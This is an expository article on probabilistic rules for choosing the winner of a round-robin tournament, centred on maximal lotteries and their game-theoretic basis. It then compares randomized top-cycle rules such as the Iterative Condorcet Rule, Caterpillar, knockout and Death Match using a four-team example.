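# Maximal lotteries and other probabilistic rules for choosing the winner of a round-robin tournament

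## Why would anyone choose a tournament's winner by chance?

In a round-robin tournament, every team plays every other team once, as in the four-team groups at the football World Cup. In the theory, no match ends in a draw. A team that beats all the others is called a *Condorcet winner*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied the same situation in elections. When there is a Condorcet winner, hardly anyone disputes that it should take the title. Quite often there isn't one, and several teams have a decent claim.

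A *probabilistic rule* gives each team a probability of winning the title, computed from the match results, and the winner is then drawn by lot. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many comparisons or people's preferences into one decision, have proposed several such rules, including the maximal lottery, whose probabilities come from game theory. The argument for drawing lots, which may seem odd in a contest of skill, starts with an example of three teams.

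### Three teams in a circle

A tournament can be drawn as a graph, with each team as a point and each result as an arrow from the winner to the loser. The same information fits into a matrix, a square table with one row and one column per team. An entry is +1 if the row's team beat the column's team, −1 if it lost, and 0 on the diagonal, since no team plays itself. Each row adds up to that team's wins minus its losses.

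A *cycle* is a closed loop of arrows. The smallest has three teams, where a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The rows of its matrix are (0, +1, −1), (−1, 0, +1) and (+1, −1, 0). If we rename a to b, b to c and c to a, the results become "b beats c, c beats a, a beats b", which are the same results in a different order. A rule that depends only on the results, not on the teams' names, must therefore give each team the same probability, 1/3.

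A rule that names one winner without chance cannot do this. It has to give one of the three teams probability 1 and the others 0. Since the results don't distinguish the teams, the rule has to use something else to choose, such as alphabetical order or who registered first.

One way out is to let the rule return a set of co-winners, as *tournament solutions*, the set-valued rules that fill most of the older literature, do. They obey the same constraint, which *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) states formally: if some relabelling preserves every result and carries team x to team y, the rule must choose both or neither. In the three-team cycle, all three teams are therefore champions, which works if they can share a trophy but not if only one can advance to the next round. Altman and Klienberg (2010), in *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections*, point out that chance offers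 an easy solution, since any rule stops favouring labels if the organisers first shuffle the teams' names at random.

Sports bodies have long accepted choosing a winner by chance as a last resort. Csató and Gyimesi (2026), in *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*, list the eight criteria that ranked World Cup groups up to 2022. They start with points, go on to goal difference, goals scored, the matches among the tied teams and fair-play points, and end with the drawing of lots. In 2026 the official FIFA world ranking replaced the lots. This removes the luck, but it brings in matches from outside the group and always favours the team with better past results. If only the tournament's own matches may decide the title, organisers must still draw lots when those matches leave a perfect tie.

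### Majority votes as matches

Everything so far also applies to elections, where the teams are candidates and x beats y if more voters prefer x to y than y to x. If the number of voters is odd and each voter ranks all the candidates without ties, every match has a winner, so the majority results form a tournament.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three voters have the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. McGarvey proved in 1953 that every possible tournament can arise from the majority preferences of some electorate. Results about rules that use only wins and losses therefore apply to both sport and majority voting.

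Cycles occur in real elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes the 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California, where voters ranked three candidates. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. A rule that uses only who beat whom has to treat the three alike, though a rule that also uses the margins can distinguish between them.

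### How often is the undefeated team missing?

Suppose every match is a fair coin flip. A given team plays n − 1 matches and wins them all with probability $1/2^{n-1}$. Two teams can't both go undefeated, because they play each other, so the n separate chances simply add up:

$$P(\text{some team is undefeated}) = \frac{n}{2^{n-1}}$$

If each match is a fair coin flip, the probability that one team beats all the others, making it a Condorcet winner, is 3/4 for three teams, 1/2 for four, and 10/512, or about 2%, for ten. Under this model, a large league almost never has a Condorcet winner.

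The model is too pessimistic, though. Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, note that stronger teams tend to beat weaker ones, and that if a beats b and b beats c, then a will probably beat c as well. The exceptions include "bogey teams", weak sides that keep beating a supposedly stronger opponent. If every match were a coin flip, 25% of trios would be cyclic, because two of the eight possible sets of results among three players are cycles. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) looked at pairs of professional tennis players together with opponents both had faced, and found cycles in 13.87% of such trios in the women's game and 12.37% in the men's. Cycles are still common in tennis, then, at about half the coin-flip rate.

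Elections are more orderly again. Each voter's ranking is free of cycles, and some of that order survives the counting. Even if voters pick their rankings completely at random, a Condorcet winner among seven candidates exists at least 63% of the time, according to a calculation that Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) cite in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*; seven coin-flipping teams would manage 7/64, about 11%. Real voters are less random than that. Todd and Volić counted Condorcet winners in large collections of ranked ballots:

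| Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 536 of 538 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,056 of 1,070 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 of 328 |
| Polls on a free internet voting service | 73.6% of 22,309 |

The internet polls that did have a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots, while the public elections had thousands of voters. With so few ballots, exact ties between two options are also more likely. The type of question also seems to matter. In the mixed collection from *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which includes rankings built from Formula 1 and Tour de France results, 86% of cases have an option that beats every other outright. Among rankings of cities, only 37% do, and in another 28%, some city loses to no other but ties with at least one.

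So a rule for choosing a winner when no one is undefeated would seldom be needed in a large public election. It would matter more in small polls, in choices from long lists, and in sport between well-matched sides, where the figures that treat each result as a coin flip are least inaccurate.

### What a probabilistic rule is

Formally, a probabilistic rule is a function that takes a tournament and assigns each team a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The definition doesn't specify how organisers should use these probabilities, and they could use them in at least three ways.

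The simplest way to interpret the probabilities is as the odds in a draw for the title. Altman and Kleinberg also mention dividing the prize money in the same proportions. In the three-team cycle, each team would get a third of the money and no draw would be needed. The third interpretation suits repeated decisions. Brandl and colleagues give the example of coworkers who must decide every day where to have lunch. They would eat at a restaurant with probability 1/3 about every third day.

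Such shares can arise without anyone calculating them. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, imagine an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option. In every round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and picks the option she prefers, which wins that round. She then relabels the losing ball to match and puts both back. Occasionally, somebody relabels a random ball with a random option, so no option disappears for good. If the urn is large and the random relabelling rare, the share of rounds each option wins settles close to its probability in a maximal lottery.

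### Four teams, and two of them level

Because the three-team cycle is symmetric, every rule that ignores the teams' names gives each team a 1/3 chance of winning, so comparing rules requires a different example. The smallest tournament on which sensible rules give different probabilities has four teams, and it is the running example here: a beats b and d; b beats c and d; c beats a; d beats c.

| | a | b | c | d | Wins |
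|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| **b** | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| **c** | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **d** | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The six matches can turn out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and 24 of these are the running example with the names shuffled. In another 32, some team is undefeated, and in the remaining 8, three teams beat each other in a circle and all beat the fourth. The running example can also arise from a vote with just three voters, whose rankings are a-b-d-c, b-d-c-a and c-a-b-d.

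The first thing most people would try is to count wins. Theorists call this the Copeland rule, and Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, describe it as ubiquitous in sport. Here it leaves a and b tied on two wins. With four teams it can never do better than that, because whenever the undefeated team is missing, either two or three teams share the lead. In larger fields counting wins is more useful. Malinovsky and Moon (2022), in *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score*, give the chance that coin-flip results put one team alone at the top, which can be set beside the chance of an undefeated team:

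| Teams | One team is undefeated | One team alone has the most wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 31% | 59% |
| 6 | 19% | 63% |
| 8 | 6% | 60% |
| 10 | 2% | 61% |
| 12 | 0.6% | 62% |

Malinovsky and Moon prove that the right-hand column approaches 100% as the number of teams grows, but the rise is very slow. In their simulations, it is about 78% for a hundred teams. Even a sole leader may not lead by much. Fey observes in *Choosing from a Large Tournament* that in large coin-flip tournaments the gap between the best and second-best win counts is almost always tiny relative to the number of teams, and that calling the leader significantly better than the runner-up is therefore unpersuasive.

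A head-to-head tie-break would choose a, because a beat b. Symmetry allows this. The only renaming of the four teams that leaves the results unchanged is the one that keeps every name the same, so a rule can always pick the team in a's position without favouring a label. The argument from the three-team cycle therefore doesn't require chance here.

But other tie-breaks look just as reasonable. The teams that a defeated have three wins between them and those that b defeated have two, which again favors a. Comparing defeats favors b, whose only loss was to a, which won twice, while a lost to c, which won once. Team c can also reasonably object to giving a's victory over b so much weight when c beat a. Brandl and colleagues report that Condorcet himself regarded the absence of a majority winner as a tie. On that view, the tournament has no clear winner, and chance is as appropriate here as in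 the three-team cycle. Someone who thinks a has earned the title will disagree, and no theorem settles the question. A more practical argument for chance is that a rule that always picks one definite winner can make it very rewarding to throw a match.

### Who deserves any chance at all?

Even those who accept a draw will want to keep some teams out of it. Two ideas do most of this work.

The *top cycle* is the smallest non-empty set of teams whose members all beat every team outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle is that team alone. Otherwise, it can narrow the field without leaving a single winner. In the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, another of Todd and Volić's cases, Arab beat Gordon, Gordon beat Worlobah and Worlobah beat Arab, while all three beat both of the remaining candidates, so the top cycle is those three. In the running example, the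 top cycle contains all four teams, because a beats b, b beats d, d beats c and c beats a, so no smaller group beats everyone outside it.

*Covering* gives a reason to exclude d that the top cycle does not. A team x is covered if it loses to some team y that also beats every team x beats. In the example, b covers d because d beat only c, and b beat both c and d. The case for excluding d is even clearer in the three-voter election above, where every voter ranks b over d. The other three teams are uncovered. Team a lost only to c, but a beat b and c did not. Team b lost only to a, but b beat c and a did not. Team c lost to b and d, but c beat a and neither of them did. The Banks set, which is more selective still, builds on cycle-free groups of teams.

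A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it gives a Condorcet winner probability 1 whenever there is one. A rule can look fair and still fail this condition. For example, one rule draws two teams at random and gives the title to whichever won their match. In the running example, a and b each win the title with probability 1/3, and c and d each with probability 1/6, in proportion to their wins. But in a ten-team league, an undefeated team would take the title only if it was drawn, which happens one time in five. Schneider and colleagues find it hard to imagine a successful sports format in which a competitor could win every match and still leave with nothing.

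A rule is *monotone* if no team can raise its probability of winning the tournament by losing a match it could have won. The two-team draw is monotone because each extra win adds to a team's chances. Without monotonicity, a team might do best by playing badly, which would make the results a poor guide to the teams' strength.

Even together, the two conditions are weak. One crude rule gives the title to the undefeated team if there is one, and otherwise draws among all the teams with equal odds. This rule is Condorcet-consistent. It is also monotone, because a team that throws a match can lose its own perfect record or give one to its opponent, but can never take one away from a third team. Yet it gives d the same chance as b. Worse, in a group of four where three teams beat each other in a circle and all beat the fourth, the fourth team would win the title one time in four despite losing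 every match.

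## How does a maximal lottery set each team's chances?

Unlike drawing lots among all the teams, a maximal lottery never gives the title to a team that lost every match. Its probabilities come from a game in which two players each name a team, and a team that neither player should name has no chance of the title.

### Two players each name a team

The game starts from a finished tournament, so both players know every result. Each secretly writes down the name of a team. If they name different teams, the player whose team won the match between those teams collects 1 from the other. If they name the same team, neither collects anything. Game theorists call this the *tournament game*. It is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses, and both players have the same options. A player who names x against y gains the entry in row x and column y of the win-loss matrix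 M.

When three teams beat each other in a circle, this game is rock-paper-scissors. The running example adds a second, inferior pair of scissors. Team a is rock, c is paper, and b and d are both scissors, with b beating d. Thananopavarn (2024) analyses exactly this game in *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants*.

A player who always names the same team will lose to anyone who notices, unless that team is undefeated. It is safer to choose at random. A *mixed strategy* gives each team a probability of being named, and these probabilities add up to 1, so it is the same kind of list that a probabilistic rule produces. If a player uses the probabilities p and the opponent names y, the player's average gain is

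$$\sum_x p_x M_{xy} = P(\text{the drawn team beat } y) - P(\text{the drawn team lost to } y)$$

This is the entry of $p^{T}M$ in column y. A *maximal lottery* is a list of non-negative probabilities, adding up to 1, for which

$$p^{T}M \ge 0 \quad \text{in every column.}$$

In other words, a team drawn from p is at least as likely to beat any given opponent as to lose to it. Checking single opponents is enough, because the expected result against a randomly chosen opponent is a weighted average of the results against single ones. Game theorists call such a p an *optimal strategy*. If both players use one, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can gain by switching strategies.

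If the organisers simply name a champion that has lost a match, a critic can point to a team that beat it. This is one reason to let the game's solution decide the title, even though nobody decides a league by playing the game. Rivest and Shen, in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, develop this idea into a contest between voting systems. Two systems each pick a winner from the same ballots, and the system whose winner more voters prefer scores the difference. They argue that every system that avoids chance loses this contest to some rival, while a system that plays the optimal strategy loses to none.

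In a tournament, the corresponding guarantee is that any other team a critic proposes before the draw is at least as likely to have lost to the drawn champion as to have beaten it. This guarantee applies only to the chances before the draw, and the champion may well have lost to the critic's favourite.

### Checking the columns

If some team is undefeated, its row contains only +1s apart from the 0 on the diagonal, so giving it probability 1 satisfies every column. No other lottery does, because every other team has a −1 in the undefeated team's column, and any probability placed on them makes that column's total negative. Maximal lotteries are therefore Condorcet-consistent. Conversely, a team can have probability 1 only if it beat everyone, since otherwise the total would be negative in the column of a team that beat it. Brandl and colleagues observe that the lottery is random exactly when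 Condorcet would have declared a tie.

For the three-team cycle, the columns require $p_c \ge p_b$, $p_a \ge p_c$ and $p_b \ge p_a$. Together, these inequalities force the three probabilities to be equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3.

In the running example, each column compares the teams that beat a given opponent with the teams that lost to it:

| Opponent | Lost to | Beat | Condition | With p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) |
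|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | c | b, d | $p_c \ge p_b + p_d$ | 1/3 ≥ 1/3 |
| **b** | a | c, d | $p_a \ge p_c + p_d$ | 1/3 ≥ 1/3 |
| **c** | b, d | a | $p_b + p_d \ge p_a$ | 1/3 ≥ 1/3 |
| **d** | a, b | c | $p_a + p_b \ge p_c$ | 2/3 ≥ 1/3 |

So teams a, b and c each have a 1/3 chance and d has none. Equal chances for all four would fail the first condition, because the drawn team would beat team a with probability 1/4 and lose to it with probability 1/2.

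The table also leads to the answer without any guessing. Chaining the first three conditions gives

$$p_b + p_d \;\ge\; p_a \;\ge\; p_c + p_d \;\ge\; p_b + 2p_d$$

The two ends of the chain can agree only if $p_d = 0$. What remains is the three-team cycle again, with 1/3 each.

If five teams are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two, every team has two wins and two defeats. Equal odds of 1/5 make every column total (2 − 2)/5 = 0. The game "rock paper scissors lizard Spock" has this structure. Thananopavarn proves more generally that if all teams have the same number of wins, they all get equal chances. All teams can have the same number of wins only when the number of teams is odd, since each must win exactly half of its n − 1 matches.

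A team with more wins can have a lower chance. In a five-team example that Thananopavarn calls "Rock Paper Scissors Turtle Balloon", v beats w, w beats x, y and z, and each of those three beats v, while x, y and z beat each other in a circle. The maximal lottery gives v a chance of 1/3 with one win, and gives x, y and z 1/9 each with two wins.

| Team | Wins | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 1/3 |
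| w | 3 | 1/3 |
| x, y, z | 2 each | 1/9 each |

Team v has the fewest wins, but its chance is three times that of any team with two wins because v is the only team that beat w. If v's probability were too low, a player who always named w would come out ahead on average. The lottery sets the probabilities so that no opponent can gain on average, so they don't rank the teams by strength. A supporter of x may reasonably find this hard to accept.

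### Why there is always one

It isn't obvious that every tournament has a maximal lottery. A lottery that always picks the same team behaves exactly like that team, so lotteries can form cycles just as teams do, and every lottery might lose to some other lottery.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 rules this out. It states that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has a *value* v. One player has a mixed strategy that secures an average gain of at least v whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that keeps that gain to at most v. The tournament game is the same for both players, so both can secure the same average gain. The first can secure v and the second −v, so v = 0. A mixed strategy that secures an average gain of at least 0 whatever the opponent does is a maximal lottery.

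A solution exists by the theorem, and linear programming finds it. A *linear program* maximises a quantity subject to conditions that contain the unknowns only in weighted sums. Here the unknowns are the n probabilities and a guaranteed gain g. The program maximises g while requiring that every column total is at least g, no probability is negative, and the probabilities add up to 1. The largest possible g is 0, and the probabilities that achieve it are a maximal lottery. Standard software solves this easily, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of teams.

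Small cases can be solved by hand by guessing which teams have positive probability, requiring each of their columns to total exactly 0, and solving the resulting equations. The solution must then have no negative probabilities, and no other column can total less than 0. In larger tournaments there are too many groups of teams to try. Without draws, the number of teams with positive probability is always odd, but that still leaves 524,288 possible groups in a league of twenty. Thananopavarn also warns that solving the equations for all the teams at once works only if every answer is positive. Otherwise, the solution may not be the equilibrium.

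### Why there is only one

A tournament without draws has only one maximal lottery, so the rule produces a single list of probabilities. Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997), in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, proved that the equilibrium is unique whenever all payoffs off the diagonal are odd whole numbers, as +1 and −1 are. The proof below uses the *determinant* of a square matrix, a number that is zero exactly when the matrix turns some non-zero vector into the zero vector.

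The determinant of the matrix of results among any k teams is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and every column and a plus or minus sign. A product that includes a diagonal entry is 0, and every other product is +1 or −1. The number of nonzero products is the number of ways to rearrange k objects so that none keeps its place, which is 1, 2, 9, 44 and 265 for k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. For even k this number is odd, because it equals k times the number for k − 1, plus 1. A sum of an odd number of +1s and −1s is odd, so the determinant for an even-sized group is never 0.

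If a group has an odd number of teams, $k$, the determinant of its win-loss matrix is always zero. Swapping the rows and columns of any matrix leaves its determinant unchanged. In a win-loss matrix, the swap also reverses the sign of every entry, which multiplies the determinant by $(-1)^k$, or −1 because $k$ is odd. The determinant therefore equals its own negative. Brandl (2016) notes this for any matrix of this type in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

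Suppose that p and q are both maximal lotteries, and that one player uses p and the other uses q. Neither player loses on average, and their gains add up to zero, so both average gains are zero. The average gain from p is the average of its column totals, weighted by the probabilities in q. None of those totals is negative, so p must score exactly 0 against every team with a positive probability in q. By the same argument, q scores 0 against every team with a positive probability in p, and each lottery scores 0 against the teams with a positive probability in it.

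Let U be the set of teams that have positive probability in p or q. The matrix of U turns both p and q into zero, so U can't have an even number of teams. Removing one team leaves an even number, so the smaller matrix has a non-zero determinant. The vectors that the full matrix of U turns into zero therefore all lie on a single line. Both p and q lie on that line, and the entries of each add up to 1, so p and q are equal.

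The same argument with q = p shows that the support, the set of teams with positive probability, always has an odd number of members, so a maximal lottery may draw among three or five teams but never two. The lottery also beats each team outside its support more often than it loses to it. If an outside team were level with the lottery, adding it to the support would create an even-sized group whose matrix turned p into zero, which the same argument rules out. Laslier and Laslier (2013) combine these results in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*: a team has a positive chance exactly when it is level with the lottery, and no chance when it is behind.

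Parity also limits the probabilities. Thananopavarn proves that each positive probability, in lowest terms, has an odd numerator and an odd denominator, so no team has a chance of exactly 1/2. The positive probabilities can be written over a common denominator, with whole-number numerators that share no common factor and add up to the denominator. For each team in the support, the numerators of the supported teams it beats and of those it loses to have equal sums, so the other teams' numerators add up to an even number. Each numerator is therefore odd if the denominator is odd, and even if it is even. The numerators can't all be even, since they would share the factor 2, so they and the denominator are all odd.

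#### What being level implies

Let x be a team in the support, and let h be the probability that the drawn team beats x. Since x is level with the lottery, h is also the probability that the drawn team loses to x, so $p_x + 2h = 1$.

One consequence concerns the two-team draw. If the organisers draw both teams from the maximal lottery, allowing the same team to come up twice, and give the title to the winner of their match, the match changes nobody's chances. Team x takes the title if both draws produce x, or if one produces x and the other a team that x beat. The probability of this is

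$$p_x^2 + 2p_x h = p_x(p_x + 2h) = p_x$$

Laslier and Laslier also prove the converse. If this procedure leaves a list of probabilities unchanged, that list is the optimal strategy for the tournament among the teams it includes.

A second consequence is that no team's chance can exceed 1/3 unless some team is undefeated. Among the members of the support that beat x, gains and losses against each other cancel out, so at least one of them, y, does not lose on balance to the rest of that group. Team y also beat x, which adds $p_x$ to its expected score. Since y's expected score against the whole lottery is zero, it must have a net loss of at least $p_x$ against the teams that x beat. Those teams have a combined probability of h, so $h \ge p_x$, and $p_x + 2h = 1$ then gives $p_x \le 1/3$.

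In a group of four, the rule is therefore simple enough to apply without a computer. If a team is undefeated, it wins the title. Otherwise, the support consists of three teams that beat one another in a circle. Each of them has a 1/3 chance, and the fourth team has none. With five teams, the only possible chances are 0, 1/9, 1/5, 1/3 and 1, according to Thananopavarn's catalogue of small games.

### What draws change

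If two teams draw, M gets a 0 off the diagonal. The minimax theorem and the linear program still apply, but the uniqueness proof fails because it needs every off-diagonal entry to be odd. For example, if there are only two teams and they draw, any split of the probability between them is a maximal lottery.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, give a more awkward case. Team a beats b, b beats c, and a and c draw. A maximal lottery gives b no chance of the title, a any probability from 1/2 to 1, and c the rest. Choosing a with certainty seems right, since a is unbeaten and c didn't win a match, but the definition also allows an even split between a and c.

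The organisers then need a second rule to choose within the range. Rivest and Shen propose the lottery with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which treats the candidates symmetrically and is easy to compute. In this example it gives a and c a probability of one half each, which is hard to defend in sport. A league might instead favour unbeaten teams in such cases, or avoid draws by settling each level match with a penalty shoot-out.

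Replacing the draw with a win for either team can change the chances a great deal. If a wins the match, a is undefeated and therefore certain of the title. If c wins, the three teams have beaten each other in a circle, and b's chance rises from 0 to 1/3. In games where payoffs can be any size, even a tiny advantage can matter. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) gives a four-option example in which the payoff between the first two options is exactly zero, and an optimal strategy can give the first option any probability from 1/3 to 2/3. If that payoff favours the first option even slightly, the only optimal strategy gives it a probability close to 2/3. By symmetry, an equally small advantage for the second option brings the first option's probability close to 1/3.

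If there is more than one maximal lottery, there are infinitely many, because any mixture of two maximal lotteries is also maximal. Brandl proves that a unique optimal strategy always has a support of odd size, whatever the payoffs. An even-sized support, like the one shared by a and c, can therefore occur only when there are infinitely many maximal lotteries.

In elections with complete rankings, draws can arise only if the number of voters is even. Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters, placing voters and candidates at random on a sphere and having each voter rank the candidates by distance. They found a Condorcet winner in about 64.3% of the elections. Using vote margins instead of plain wins as payoffs, they found a unique optimal strategy in about 77.1%. Brandl and Brandt (2026) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that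 adding a single voter to an electorate with several maximal lotteries leaves exactly one, whatever ranking that voter submits.

### Which teams get no chance

In the running example, the lottery gives d no chance of winning because b covers d. In the tournament game, naming b is never worse than naming d and is sometimes better. The same reasoning applies to every covered team.

A maximal lottery gives every covered team probability 0. To see why, suppose y covers x and x has a positive probability. Then x is in the support, so it would win as often as it loses against a team drawn from the lottery. Against any third team, y does at least as well as x, because y beat every team that x beat. Against x, y wins, whereas x would only tie with itself. Since the lottery sometimes picks x, y would win more often than it loses against the lottery, which the definition forbids.

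A team outside the top cycle therefore has no chance of being chosen. It lost to every team in the top cycle, and the only teams it can have beaten are others outside the cycle, which also lost to every team in it. Each team in the top cycle therefore covers it.

The reverse does not hold, because an uncovered team can also have probability 0. Thananopavarn mentions a six-team tournament, which Stephen Maurer published in 1980, in which no team is covered. The support always contains an odd number of teams, so it can't include all six, and at least one uncovered team has no chance. This makes the maximal lottery stricter than covering alone, and harder to explain. An official can tell a covered team which rival outdid it, but can only show an uncovered team with probability 0 the solution of a linear program.

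The support of the maximal lottery is called the *bipartisan set*, a name that Brandl, Brandt and Stricker trace to the economist Roger Myerson. The name refers to two parties competing for votes. Each party picks a platform from the same list, and the party whose platform a majority prefers wins. If the parties care only about winning, they face the tournament game, and the bipartisan set consists of the platforms they might adopt in equilibrium. The bipartisan set is {a, b, c} in the running example and has at most five members in Maurer's tournament. Brandl's results imply that if every match is a coin flip, every odd-sized group of teams is equally likely to be the bipartisan set, so it contains half the teams on average.

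Electowiki's *Bipartisan set* gives the original definition, which uses only who beats whom, but then suggests computing the set from the matrix of vote margins. Using margins as payoffs changes the game, and Brandl, Brandt and Stricker cite an example in which the two versions of the set have no candidate in common.

### An idea with many discoverers

Germain Kreweras proposed the lottery in 1965, in a chapter on combining people's rankings. His version used only wins and losses. Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984, named maximal lotteries, and allowed the payoffs to depend on the size of each majority. According to Rivest and Shen, Fishburn credited Kreweras with the first mention.

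Other researchers also arrived at this lottery. In 1992 Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover asked whether elections should adopt Condorcet's approach after two centuries, and their answer involved the same lottery. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton reached it in 1993 through economics and the competition between two parties. The graph theorists David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan, who were interested in games played on the points of a graph, published their main study in 1995. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) credits Fisher and Ryan, and Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, with proving independently that the equilibrium is unique. Laslier and Laslier describe Fisher and Ryan's proof as linear algebra and the economists' proof as a direct parity argument.

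Brandl notes that Irving Kaplansky had already observed in 1945 that a symmetric game with an even number of options can't have a unique optimal strategy that uses all of them. Kaplansky was writing about von Neumann's theory of games, not tournaments.

The computer scientists Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen presented the margin version in 2010 as the "GT method", for game theory. Later authors list them among the rediscoverers, but Rivest and Shen cite Kreweras, Fishburn and the French economists, and claim novelty mainly for the contest between voting systems. They went further than most in recommending the method for real elections. They offered a variant for people who object to lotteries, which elects the candidate with the highest probability and breaks ties alphabetically. With margins as payoffs, such ties should be uncommon in a large electorate. With plain wins and losses, the variant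 is of little use to small leagues, because in a group of four without an undefeated team, three teams always tie on 1/3 and alphabetical order would determine the winner.

Rémi Peyre and Lê Nguyên Hoang brought the method to a wider public in France under the name *scrutin de Condorcet randomisé*, or randomised Condorcet voting. Hoang's YouTube videos about it became very popular.

The result was probably discovered so many times partly because each field had its own word for the objects being compared, such as candidates, platforms or the nodes of a graph. Designers of rock-paper-scissors variants use different terms again. They want games in which every object is worth choosing, a property close to what *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) calls "playability". Thananopavarn also came to the subject through such games. After presenting it at a summer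 mathematics programme in 2024, he proved again that the equilibrium is unique and that its support contains an odd number of objects. His paper describes the general question as unexplored and cites none of the earlier proofs.

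## How do rules built on the top cycle set the chances?

A fan has to work through a set of inequalities to check a maximal lottery. Six other rules each set the chances by a procedure that an official could carry out in front of a crowd, using slips of paper and the league's results, although one of these procedures would never end. When a rule has two teams "meet", they don't play again, and the official looks up who won their match.

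All six rules give the title only to teams in the top cycle, the smallest group of teams that all beat everyone outside it. They divide the chances within that group quite differently. In the running example, where a beats b and d, b beats c and d, c beats a, and d beats c, team a's chance ranges from 1/4 to 2/3 depending on the rule.

### Six procedures

The *Top Cycle Rule* gives every team in the top cycle the same chance. The top cycle consists of a team with the most wins, every team that beat it, every team that beat one of those, and so on. In the example, starting from a, the top cycle includes c, which beat a, and then b and d, which beat c, so each team has a chance of 1/4.

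Altman and Kleinberg discuss this rule together with the *Iterative Condorcet Rule*, which makes more use of the results. If some team beat all the others, it wins. If not, the official removes a team at random and checks again among those that remain. In the example nobody is undefeated, so one of the four has to go:

- Without a, team b has beaten both c and d, and wins.
- Without c, team a has beaten both b and d, and wins.
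- Without b, the other three form a circle: a beats d, d beats c, c beats a.
- Without d, the other three form a circle: a beats b, b beats c, c beats a.

A circle needs a second removal, after which one of the two remaining teams has beaten the other. By symmetry, each team in the circle wins with probability 1/3. Adding up the cases gives

$$p_a = \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac1{12} = \tfrac5{12}, \quad p_b = \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{12} = \tfrac13, \quad p_c = \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac1{12} = \tfrac16, \quad p_d = \tfrac1{12}.$$

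In the *Randomized Voting Caterpillar*, the teams line up in random order. The first two meet, and the winner of each match meets the next team in line until the line is empty. The name comes from the diagram of the schedule, which has one long spine with a team hanging off it at every match.

To find the odds, sort the line-ups by the team that comes last. If a is last, b has already seen off c and d, and a beats b. If c is last, a has seen off b and d, and c beats a. If b is last, it faces the survivor of a circle. In a circle the third team to enter always wins, because it beat whichever team won the first match, so b is equally likely to face a, c or d. It loses to a and beats the other two. If d is last, it is equally likely to face a, b or c, and beats only c. So

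$$p_a = \tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac5{12}, \quad p_b = \tfrac14\left(\tfrac23 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac14, \quad p_c = \tfrac14, \quad p_d = \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac1{12}.$$

Coming last is a big advantage here: the last team in line takes the title three times out of four.

The *Randomized Single Elimination Bracket* is an ordinary knockout with a random draw. If the number of teams is not a power of two, Schneider and colleagues fill the empty places with dummies that lose to every real team, in effect giving some teams a bye. With four teams, there are only three different draws. If a meets b and c meets d, a beats d in the final. If a meets d and b meets c, a beats b in the final. If a meets c and b meets d, c knocks out a and then loses the final to b. Team a therefore has a 2/3 chance of winning, b has a 1/3 chance, and c and d have none.

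Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, note that the odds stay the same if the official draws new pairs before every round instead of fixing the whole bracket at the start. They also introduce *Randomized Death Match*, in which the official picks two surviving teams at random, removes the loser, and repeats until one team is left. Unlike in the Caterpillar, the winner goes back into the pool and may sit out the next match.

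The first match in Death Match is equally likely to be any of six pairs. If c meets b or d, then c goes out, and a has beaten both of the others that remain. If a meets c, then a goes out and b has beaten both of the others. The remaining three pairs each leave a circle: a against b removes b, while a against d and b against d both remove d. In a circle the team that sits out the next match wins, so each has a chance of 1/3. That gives

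$$p_a = \tfrac26 + \tfrac36\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac12, \quad p_b = \tfrac16 + \tfrac26\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac5{18}, \quad p_c = \tfrac36\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac16, \quad p_d = \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac1{18}.$$

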